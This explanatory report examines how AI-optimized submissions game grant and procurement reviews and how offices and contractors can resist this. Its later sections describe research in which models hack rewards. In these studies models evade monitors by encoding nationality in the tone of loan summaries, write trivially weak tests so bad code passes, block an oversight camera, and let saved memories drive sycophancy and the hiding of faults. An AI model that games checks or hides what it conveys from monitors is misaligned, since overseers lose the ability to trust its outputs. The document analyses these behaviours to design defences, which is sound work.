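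If all 27 versions were equally good, the best score among them would still be about two standard errors too high on average, through luck. Private testing is still defensible because versions usually do differ, and people benefit if a company releases the one they prefer. Luck in the private tests also stops mattering if the released version is ranked only on new votes. But a version chosen because voters liked it may still be better at pleasing voters than at giving right answers, as in the experiments with chatbot votes by Wen and colleagues.

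Companies also learned from the Arena's data. Google received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, even limited extra data from the site can improve a model's relative performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a set of test questions like those people ask there. This shows that access to a gatekeeper's data can help a lot in passing its tests. It doesn't show how much any company's rank rose, because 112% is the largest gain and comes from a separate test.

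A procurement office gives some firms a similar advantage if it comments informally on their drafts. It could instead offer every bidder the same number of consultations, keep a record of them, and count each one as a test of its reviewers.

### Screening by AI

In a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded to the surge by introducing AI tools. One of the most disputed uses was in a June 2026 call for proposals from CRANE, a UKRI-funded cyber security research network, which offered about £580,000 for pilot projects. CRANE (2026) said that it might use AI tools in "initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that panel members would decide the final ranking.

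AI then rejected half of the proposals before any person had seen them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported. After academics protested, CRANE promised to redo the review for all applicants, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). The call's wording didn't rule out rejection by AI alone, but an applicant could easily have read it as a promise that a person would look at every proposal.

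AI screening also weakens the other limits in this section. CRANE allowed each member to lead only one proposal, but an applicant can privately test any number of drafts on an AI model similar to the one used for screening. The danger is greater if the screening model compares proposals with past successes. According to Smith, Spain's La Caixa Foundation used models that scored proposals partly this way, and a system trained on approvals would be good at producing proposals that resemble earlier winners.

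UKRI sensibly plans to begin with a retrospective trial that compares AI's conclusions on past applications with the decisions people made. Most of those applicants wrote for human reviewers, so the AI's conclusions may match human decisions less often once applicants write for the AI. In ERR News' *Prorector*, Moora raised this risk about a planned Estonian trial, and added that a decision is hard to challenge when nobody can explain the AI's assessment. UKRI could measure the effect by having an AI system revise some rejected applications to improve their chances with the AI reviewer, and including both versions in the trial.

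An office that can't read every proposal can still check a sample of those its AI rejects. Suppose the AI rejects 200 of 400 proposals. If people read a random 50 of the rejected proposals and find none worth funding, the office can be 95% confident that at most about 6% of the rejections, or 12 proposals, were worth funding. The office should repeat this check every round, because applicants' writing will change as they learn what the AI accepts. The sampled proposals should remain eligible for funding.

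## Scoring what is costly to fake, and checking after approval

Limits on submissions slow learning, but an office can also change what it scores so that learning its preferences helps a system less. According to FedScoop, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) told vendors in 2026 that generative AI had made polished and technically accurate proposals easier to write, and asked them how to recognize "genuine, demonstrated hands-on capability".

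Evidence separates capable firms from weak ones when it costs the weak ones much more to supply. Suppose approval is again worth €10,000. A traffic plan based on a visit to the road costs a capable firm €1,000 and a weak firm €12,000, because the weak firm has no trained staff, so only the capable firm writes one. If AI lets either firm write a convincing plan for €50 without the visit, both will, and the plan no longer helps reviewers choose between them. Asking for a longer plan doesn't restore the difference, because the extra pages cost both firms almost nothing.

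### What happened to cover letters

The best evidence of this change comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to measure how closely letters for coding jobs were tailored to the job. Before AI writing tools were common, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their price by $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailored letters, because they took more effort to write and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job.

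After AI writing tools spread, employers valued tailored letters much less, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would finish the job. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, workers tended to put less effort into the more tailored ones.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined more than 5 million letters from the months before and after that tool's launch in April 2023. After the launch, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a callback from an employer fell by 52%. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so workers who wrote their own letters also lost some of the benefit of tailoring them. Applicants still needed a tailored letter, but it no longer set them apart, according to the economist Judd Kessler, whom Narayanan quotes in *AI removes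 frictions that organizations used to rely on*.

Employers gave 22% more weight to workers' reputation scores when choosing whom to contact, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started. Reputation may also be a poor replacement for letters, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that it and the other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. When they simulated the market with letters that conveyed nothing, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had to choose mostly on price.

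Employers in the simulation lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for the less able workers. A road office would do worse if a cheap contractor's failures cost more than its lower price saved. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages after the tool's launch. This is consistent with the simulation, because the simulation removed all the information in the letters, while the real tool wrote only 17% of them.

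### Evidence that a weak firm can't easily supply

The employers reacted within a month. They could only choose among the information the site gave them, whereas a procurement office can ask for other information.

| Evidence | What the road office could ask for | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The proposed crew repairs a short test stretch | The firm hires a better crew for the day |
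| Sample | A core drilled from a road the firm resurfaced, at a spot the office picks | The people who did that work have left |
| References | Calls to clients the office picks from a full list of contracts | Clients avoid criticism for fear of a dispute |
| Raw data | Daily site logs, which the office compares with the asphalt supplier's delivery records | AI can invent logs that nobody compares with anything |
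| Past performance | The office's own records of finished contracts | Capable newcomers have no record |

Raw data is only as hard to fake as the outside record it has to match. In the GAO's test of the Energy Star program, only outside checks led to rejections.

The office can require the expensive evidence only from firms that pass the written review. Suppose AI has raised the false-pass rate to 50%, so that out of every 100 firms, 27 good ones and 35 weak ones pass. All 62 then repair a test stretch, and 90% of the good firms and 20% of the weak ones do it well. That leaves about 24 good firms and 7 weak ones, so nearly four in five are good, about the same share as before submitters learned from past approvals. This assumes that weak firms with persuasive bids are no better at repairs than other weak firms, which seems likely.

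Sixty-two test repairs would be too expensive for a small contract, and firms without a spare crew might not apply. The office could pay for the repairs, or test only the firms it is about to choose. It could also help newcomers build a track record by reserving some small contracts that don't require one.

### Giving manipulable evidence less weight

Few offices can ignore written material altogether, so they have to decide how much it should count. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that it should count for less than the data seem to justify. In their model, an applicant's score is

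x = η + mβγ

where η is the score the applicant would get without gaming, γ is the applicant's skill at gaming, m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is the weight the gatekeeper gives it. The gatekeeper wants to know η. But the more weight it gives the score, the more applicants game it, and the more the score reflects γ instead.

Suppose η has a variance of 1, mγ has a variance of 0.875, and the two are independent. The gatekeeper's average squared error is then

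(1 − β)² + 0.875β⁴

The first part is the error from giving too little weight to real differences, and the second is the error from gaming.

| Weight β | Error from underweighting | Error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A gatekeeper that set its weight from old scores, which nobody had gamed, would choose 1, which is hardly better than ignoring the score. If it kept re-estimating the weight as applicants responded, it could settle at 0.7, which matches the data applicants produce in response to that weight. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is even lower, and in this example it is about 0.6.

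A weight of 0.6 is hard to stick to because it leads applicants to game less. The scores then become reliable enough to justify a weight of 0.76, and reviewers will be tempted to use it. If applicants expect this, they game more again and the weight returns to 0.7. The office therefore has to commit to 0.6 in advance, which European procurement offices can do by publishing their weights before the deadline. In this example, the commitment reduces the error by only 9%, while moving from the old weight of 1 to 0.7 reduces it by about two-thirds.

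The result depends on applicants differing in their skill at gaming. If they all gained the same number of points from gaming, the gatekeeper could subtract them. The model also assumes that the score still reflects η. When an AI system writes a whole traffic plan from the tender documents, the plan may reflect little of the firm's own ability, and the right weight for its score is probably close to zero.

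An office also needs enough influence to change what applicants do. Frankel and Kartik point out that in a competitive market, a bank that underuses credit data just puts itself at a disadvantage. Similarly, if firms send much the same bid to 50 offices, one office that gives the bid less weight will barely affect how they write it.

### Paying people to game a score

To weight evidence well, a gatekeeper needs to know how hard each kind is to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this by paying people in Kenya to game a score. Lenders there use apps to screen applicants by how they use their phones, and 27% of adults had a loan of this kind at the time. The later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), mentions a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day.

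Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to what it guessed about them. In Nairobi, 1,557 people installed it and let it record how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. The experiment had three stages:

1. In some weeks people got a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones.
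2. In other weeks the app paid them to change one behaviour, chosen at random. It might offer 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call.
3. Finally, it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income.

The second stage gave the cost of gaming each behaviour. The researchers assumed that each further change takes more effort than the last, so that a payment of b cents per action produces b/c extra actions, where c is the estimated cost. These are the results for a payment of one cent, using costs from the paper's 2026 online appendix:

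| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Extra actions per week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People can easily send more texts, but getting others to text them is harder. A procurement office could likewise expect a firm to find it easier to change what it writes about itself than what others have to confirm. Someone at the 90th percentile of skill found gaming about twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

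In the last stage, the researchers compared two rules for guessing each characteristic. For the standard rule, they used a statistical method to select the behaviours that had best predicted the characteristic when nobody was gaming. For the robust rule, they used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond, then chose the weights that would work best after those responses. For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents per call and deducted 0.40 cents per text. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents per call but deducted only 0.11 cents per text, since anyone can send fewer texts.

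The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the rules and either kept it secret or disclosed it, along with a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The table shows the typical error in a weekly payment, measured as the root mean squared error across all the characteristics:

| | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

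Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule did only 9% worse than the secret standard rule, so it avoided most of the loss in accuracy from disclosure. An office that must publish its rule, or expects vendors to work it out, therefore has good reason to use a robust one.

Keeping the rule secret also worked well here, partly because people guessed badly. When they didn't know the rule, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the wrong direction. But nobody pooled their results, so the experiment doesn't show how long a rule would stay secret from a vendor.

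The robust rule can only preserve information that the measured behavior already contains. Phone use explained about 3% of the differences in income, so the score was a poor guide even when nobody gamed it. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could have been due to chance. Estimates of how hard each behavior is to fake can also go out of date, for example if an app starts sending texts automatically. AI has probably already made many criteria for written bids easier to fake.

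Most offices can't run an experiment of this size. The appendix examines a cheaper method, asking people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. Their answers were inaccurate and made texts seem almost as hard to manipulate as calls. Even so, for income, a rule based on these answers would have achieved about 80% of the improvement predicted for the rule based on measured costs, though for intelligence it would have achieved none. The road office could do better by testing AI revisions of old bids on its own panel, as suggested earlier, but with only one section revised at a time. It should then give less weight to the sections whose scores rise most.

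Re-estimating the rule every year is not a safe substitute. Björkegren and colleagues designed a simulation to show how badly this can fail. In it, the gatekeeper switched back and forth between two rules, each of which fitted the previous period's data well but failed as soon as people responded to it.

### Checking after approval

An inspector can later check the road a firm built, while even a good demonstration only predicts how the firm will do the work. Random back-checks were part of a set of reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, and measurements taken during real driving exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Such checks also reduce what a firm can expect to gain from a misleading bid.

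Suppose gaming gains a firm G, the office checks a share p of approvals, and a check catches a share d of the gaming. A firm that cares only about money will be deterred if the penalty F is large enough that

F > G / (p × d)

Suppose a firm gains $100,000 by gaming the review, the office checks 5% of approvals, and a check detects gaming half the time. The firm then has a 2.5% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed $4 million to deter it. If the office checks 40% of approvals, a penalty just over $500,000 is enough.

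| Share of approvals checked | Share of gaming a check catches | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | $20 million |
| 5% | 50% | $4 million |
| 40% | 50% | $500,000 |
| 40% | 90% | $278,000 |
| 100% | 50% | $200,000 |

The penalty includes everything the firm loses, so if the firm has to give back the $100,000, the fine can be smaller by that amount. The top row shows the case where AI makes false records so convincing that checks catch only a tenth of the gaming. An office can't know which row applies to it unless it tests its own inspectors.

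At $2,000 each, checking 5 of every 100 approvals costs $10,000, and checking 40 costs $80,000. But rare checks with huge penalties are hard on honest firms. If 2% of checks on honest firms lead to a false accusation, an honest firm loses an average of $4,000 per approval under either policy. Checking 5% of approvals gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $4 million, which would bankrupt most contractors. Checking 40% gives it a 1 in 125 chance of losing $500,000. Officials and courts are also less likely to impose a penalty that seems out of proportion to the offence, and firms will notice if they never impose it.

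The simplest penalty is to withhold money the office hasn't paid yet. Payments on Freelancer.com are typically divided into milestones, and a road office could similarly hold back 10% of the price, or $200,000 on a $2 million contract, until the road has survived a winter. By the formula, this deters the firm only if the office checks nearly every contract, or if its checks catch well over half of the gaming. The office can realistically check every contract because it has to inspect each road anyway before it releases the money.

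A performance bond can cover a larger sum. A bank or insurer promises to pay the office if the contractor fails to do the work, and can usually reclaim the money from the contractor. The office gets paid even if the contractor goes bankrupt. The bank or insurer risks its own money, so it has a reason to examine the contractor carefully before issuing the bond.

A firm that loses its approval loses future business. If it expects to earn $100,000 a year from the office's contracts, a six-year ban costs it up to $600,000. The same ban matters little to a firm that planned to bid only once, or whose owners can return under another company's name. An office may also hesitate to remove a contractor halfway through a job, since it would have to find another to finish the road.

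### When later checks fail

Some results arrive too late for penalties to deter cheating. If a road's foundations take ten years to fail, a $500,000 penalty at that point is worth about $232,000 today to a firm that discounts the future at 8% a year. If the firm has only a 20% chance of being caught, that no longer deters it from cheating to gain $100,000. The firm may also have closed by then, and its owners may owe nothing. The office can drill cores in the first year instead of waiting, but it then relies again on a sign of quality that firms can optimize for.

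Other harm, such as injuries from an unsafe drug or deaths in a bridge collapse, can't be undone by a fine or a bond. In such cases the office needs either stronger evidence before approval or an approval that starts small, such as one short bridge before a whole programme.

Penalties also deter only firms that know they are gaming the review. A firm may believe it can do the work and not know that its vendor's software tailored the bid to the reviewers. Making the firm liable anyway gives it a reason to ask the vendor how the software learns, but a small firm may be unable to check the answer.

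Small firms have the most trouble with bonds. An insurer is unlikely to guarantee $500,000 for a firm with $50,000 in assets, however good its crew is, so a bond requirement can exclude capable newcomers along with weak firms. Smaller contracts reduce the problem because a firm gains less by gaming the review. If it gains only $10,000, the penalty needs to be just over $50,000 at the same 40% rate of checks.

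Finally, submitters can learn from the checks themselves. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Chile, where stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish could help vendors learn how the enforcement worked and evade it. More checks can speed up this learning. Suppose a vendor's clients win 1,000 approvals a year. If the office checks 5% of them, the vendor sees 50 results a year and needs more than five years to collect 270, the number needed in the earlier example to detect the effect of one feature of a bid. If the office checks 40%, the vendor needs about eight months. An office that checks more often should therefore vary what its inspectors examine, as well as which contracts they visit.

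## Building the submitting system so that approval is not its goal

A bidder that deploys an AI system can decide how the system learns, but the gatekeeper reviewing its bids can't. For example, a road contractor that uses one system to plan its work and write its bids chooses what the system is rewarded for, what it may retain about past decisions, whether it is told who will read a bid, and who inspects its notes. If the contractor restricts its system, a competitor whose system is optimized for approval will probably win more contracts. The contractor may accept this if it pays heavy penalties when its roads fail, or if the procurement office makes the restrictions a condition of bidding.

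### What earns a reward

If the contractor rewards the system for approvals and repairs the reward whenever someone notices a trick, as Cursor did, the tricks nobody notices remain. Penalizing the gaming that a monitor detects has a similar weakness. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a small model learned to evade such monitors, although better-designed penalties were more effective.

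Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that doesn't depend on detecting the gaming. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The approval in the name comes from an overseer, a person or model that rates the system's work during training, and not from the gatekeeper. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The system takes one step, such as summarizing the contractor's past work.
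2. The overseer rates how useful that step is likely to be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens later.
3. Training reinforces the step according to this rating and any immediate reward.
4. Later events, including the gatekeeper's verdict, don't change the reward for that step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a step by its own reward plus all the rewards that follow, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …. MONA scores it by r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is the overseer's rating of the step. Suppose the system can summarize the contractor's record fairly, or slant the summary so that a later section can exaggerate the firm's experience. Approval of the finished bid earns a reward of 1.

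| Summary | Overseer's rating | Chance of approval | Score in ordinary training | Score in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.8 | 30% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Slanted | 0.6 | 60% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training favours the slanted summary, whereas MONA favours the fair one. If the slant were too subtle for the overseer to notice, both summaries would score 0.8 and MONA would give the system no reason to prefer the slanted one. But if the overseer liked the slanted summary better, MONA would favour it too. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes the incentive to influence anything after the current step, but the system can still gain by influencing the overseer, so the method depends on the overseer's judgement.

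MONA still counts immediate rewards, so the contractor would have to exclude the office's verdict from the reward for the last step, when the system submits the bid.

### The MONA experiments

In the experiment closest to a review, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model rewrite invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the data they built, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model could therefore raise its score by conveying nationality in the rewritten text in a way the monitor didn't detect.

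With ordinary training, the model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model wrote that the teacher had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the teacher had very little disposable income. The monitor almost never objected. Changing the nationality across the test applications sharply lowered the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. After training with MONA, the model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

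In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that bad programs passed. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on high-quality hidden tests. The setup was rather artificial because the researchers, to leave room for improvement, had told the model that it was a bad programmer.

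The third experiment used a small grid on which a system pushes boxes into a hole. A camera should end the game after the first box, but the system can block the camera and push in a second. Training that looked only one step ahead prevented this. When the researchers made the overseer's ratings less accurate, looking a few steps further ahead restored good performance, but looking too far ahead led the system to block the camera again.

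The main drawback of MONA is that a system trained with it won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A road contractor's system might similarly never learn an unusual maintenance schedule that would save money but looks wrong to the contractor's engineers. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

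MONA also doesn't prevent gaming that takes only one step, such as a paragraph that flatters the reader. Much of the gaming in written bids is like this. MONA would help more with a system that manages the whole process, from choosing contracts to answering the office's questions, because that system has more chances to prepare a trick in one step and use it in another.

### How the overseer should judge

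The protection depends on how the overseer arrives at a rating. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of methods, which would look roughly like this for a traffic plan:

| How the overseer rates the plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help the overseer do the job | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts whether it will help the contractor do the job | Misses flaws the overseer can't see |
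| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may rate a trick highly because it will work |
| Has someone else finish the task and scores the result | The plan can steer that person |
| Waits for the real result | Amounts to ordinary training |

They tested the fourth method on the loan task. A fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the rating for the summary. The system soon learned again to convey nationality through tone.

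By the same logic, an overseer who asks whether the office will approve the plan would make approval the goal again. An experienced bid manager might do this without meaning to, because predicting approvals is a large part of the job. An engineer who asks whether the plan would keep traffic moving is a better choice. This advice is an extrapolation, because none of the experiments used a real procurement review.

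The experiments also used overseers whose ratings were reliable enough to learn from, which a contractor can't take for granted. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried the box-pushing task with overseers trained on examples.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

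The first two rows come from the original project's data. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. The system in the last row may have avoided cheating only because it had learned to do very little. Longer training could produce either a useful system or one that cheats.

### Rewarding later results

The contractor could instead reward the system for how the roads turn out. The best evidence for this approach comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained small chatbots to help shoppers choose among products whose features the shoppers couldn't see. An AI model played the shopper. It rated the advice immediately in one version, and in the other only after a simulation showed it whether the product met its needs. The researchers then had 200 people use the chatbots.

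| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, so their immediate approval didn't show which one had misled them. But the task was easy to score, because a television either has the required resolution or doesn't.

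The two research groups disagree about which kind of reward is safer. According to the shopping study, a persuasive system can distort an evaluator's prediction, so the evaluator should see the outcome first. Farquhar and colleagues answer that outcome-based ratings encourage multi-step tricks, and they prefer to deal with flattery by other means. For the contractor, the choice depends on who measures the outcome. If the office's inspectors examine the road, the system has little influence over their findings, and rewarding later results is probably better. If the system also writes the site reports the contractor uses to judge the outcome, it could learn to improve the reports instead of the road, and MONA is the safer choice.

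Rewarding results doesn't entirely remove approval from the system's goals, because a rejected bid produces no road. Suppose a good road earns 1, a failed one −1 and a rejection 0. If the contractor succeeds 90% of the time, each approval is worth 0.8 on average, and the system still gains from gaming the review. If the contractor succeeds only 30% of the time, each approval is worth −0.4, and the system does better when the office rejects its bids. So this reward removes the incentive to game the review for weak firms, which the review is meant to exclude. However, a weak firm has no reason to set its system's rewards this way unless a failed road loses it as much money as a good one earns.

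A firm that completes three contracts a year also can't train a system on their results. It could simulate the results, as the shopping study did, but then the system might learn to write plans that work only in the simulation.

### What the system may remember

Even a system that earns no reward for approvals can learn from them by keeping notes. The simplest rule is to forbid the system from keeping any memory of decisions. In the misevolution experiments, models without memory never put past ratings ahead of a customer's interests. Shao and colleagues found that telling agents to treat memories as reference material did much less, reversing just over a quarter of the fall in the coding agent's refusals of harmful requests.

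Forbidding memory altogether also discards useful corrections. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that brings a user tea because she used to prefer it, though she now wants coffee. If it stores her correction, it makes about one mistake each time her preference changes. They prove that an assistant that never uses such corrections makes mistakes in proportion to the number of tasks. A contractor's system that couldn't remember a new drainage standard would repeat the error in every bid.

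A compromise is to keep corrections about substance and drop notes on reviewers' tastes. The same rejection letter can produce either kind of note:

| Reason in the letter | Note to keep | Note to drop |
|---|---|---|
| The plan blocks access to a school | Look for schools near the site before planning closures | This panel likes bids that mention schools |
| Reviewers couldn't tell who supervises night work | Name the supervisor and check the staff list | Write more confidently about night work |

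A note should still be useful if a different qualified reviewer reads the next bid. A note that recommends a confident tone could pass this test, because that tone may impress nearly every reviewer. So notes should also be about things people can check, such as the site, the firm's staff or the published requirements.

The memory studies cited here don't test this rule on reviewers' decisions. The closest evidence is about sycophancy towards users. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports that removing all memory greatly reduced sycophancy but made answers much less accurate. Filtering out only some memories kept answers considerably more accurate than removing them all, and still reduced sycophancy about facts in every model tested.

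Ordinary filters may not be enough, however. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) points out that the memories that cause sycophancy are relevant to the topic, so a filter that selects for relevance may keep them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested seven existing memory systems and found that they did not reliably prevent the problem.

Controlling what the system writes down works better than correcting it afterwards. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a user's questionable claim in one conversation and asked related questions in a new one. In one case, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right, and the agent later told a different person to catalogue every item. Agents relied on the claim 68.1% of the time when they had saved it and 35.6% of the time when they hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so they may have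 saved the claims that were already more convincing. In 38.8% of all runs, the saved note presented the claim as more authoritative than the user had.

Mao and colleagues tried several remedies with one model. Editing the saved note reduced failures by about a sixth, more than correcting the agent in conversation did. A strong instruction not to save the claim reduced failures to the level seen in runs where the agent had saved nothing. The contractor could go further and deny the system permission to write notes about decisions, so that a person has to approve each one.

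Storing a reviewer's letter word for word may also be safer than letting the system summarize it. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues where agents hid dangerous faults after a series of legitimate repairs, some agents had their own notes on the repairs and others had the full record. Claude Sonnet 5 hid 82% of the faults with its notes and less than 1% with the full record. The notes did more harm than the full record with all five models in this test, though in some other tasks the full record was just as harmful. Full letters also contain the reviewers' tastes, which someone would have to remove first.

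### Who reads the bid, and who reads the notes

A bid-writing system has few legitimate uses for a reviewer's name. It may help to tell the system that the reader is an engineer rather than an accountant, but the contractor can do that without naming the engineer. The contractor should also remove names from old letters and block searches for the panel's members. Like random assignment of reviewers, withholding names keeps the system from tailoring a bid to a particular reviewer's tastes. The protection is weaker in a small office, where the system might identify a reviewer from the style of the letters.

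People who earn a bonus when bids win should not inspect the system's notes. An engineer or an outside auditor has less reason to overlook a trick that helps win bids. But reading the notes isn't enough, because even notes that looked narrow often led to unsafe actions in Liang and colleagues' experiments on skipping confirmation.

Inspectors should therefore also test the notes by having the system prepare the same bid with and without them. If a note changes the work schedule, an engineer can judge whether the new schedule is better. If it changes only the emphasis, it probably records a preference. An AI inspector with its own memory needs the same scrutiny. After reading notes about users who had suffered from uncritical feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

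The procurement office can't see any of this in the finished bid. If it requires such restrictions, it should also require access to the notes and training records, because otherwise it can't check the contractor's promise to follow them.

### A system with no data about reviewers

The most restrictive option is to give the system no information about human judgement. A language model can't meet this condition, because it learned from text people wrote. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests training in computer-generated environments instead. A contractor could more easily use a scheduling program that receives only traffic counts, weather data, road conditions and costs.

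The independent-audit argument implies that approval of such a program's plan is better evidence than approval of a language model's plan. The program's faults should also be less dangerous, since a program that knows nothing about people is unlikely to manipulate them by accident.

Rejections still leak information if people redesign the program after each one. Suppose a flawed plan has a 10% chance of passing, and the contractor keeps replacing rejected plans with equally flawed ones. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that one of the first ten plans passes (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The contractor could limit this by fixing the number of redesigns in advance and telling the office how many it used. It could also have its own engineers review early versions and submit only the final one to the office. MONA needs the same precautions, because a contractor that changes its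 overseer's instructions after every rejection is also selecting for approval.

The greater loss is the guidance the program would have gotten from reviewers' objections. A plan that minimizes delays might close the only road to a hospital at night, when traffic is light. A reviewer would object immediately, but the program can't learn from the objection until someone turns it into a rule, such as keeping one lane open to every hospital. People have to foresee or discover each such requirement, and they will miss some.

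If the contractor has a language model write the bid from the program's plan, the model can make a weak plan persuasive, and much of the benefit disappears. A standard form filled in with the plan's figures would preserve more of it. This suits work with measurable requirements, such as calculating the load a bridge can carry, but not a research proposal, whose value depends largely on ideas that people have to judge.

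*Thoughts on Human Models* recommends deciding early whether a system should model people, and then either doing it very well or not doing it at all. The advice is about future systems with broadly human-level abilities. For today's bid-writing systems, it still seems worthwhile to limit part of what the system knows about people. A contractor can't remove what a language model knows about readers in general, but it can withhold what one office's reviewers have approved.
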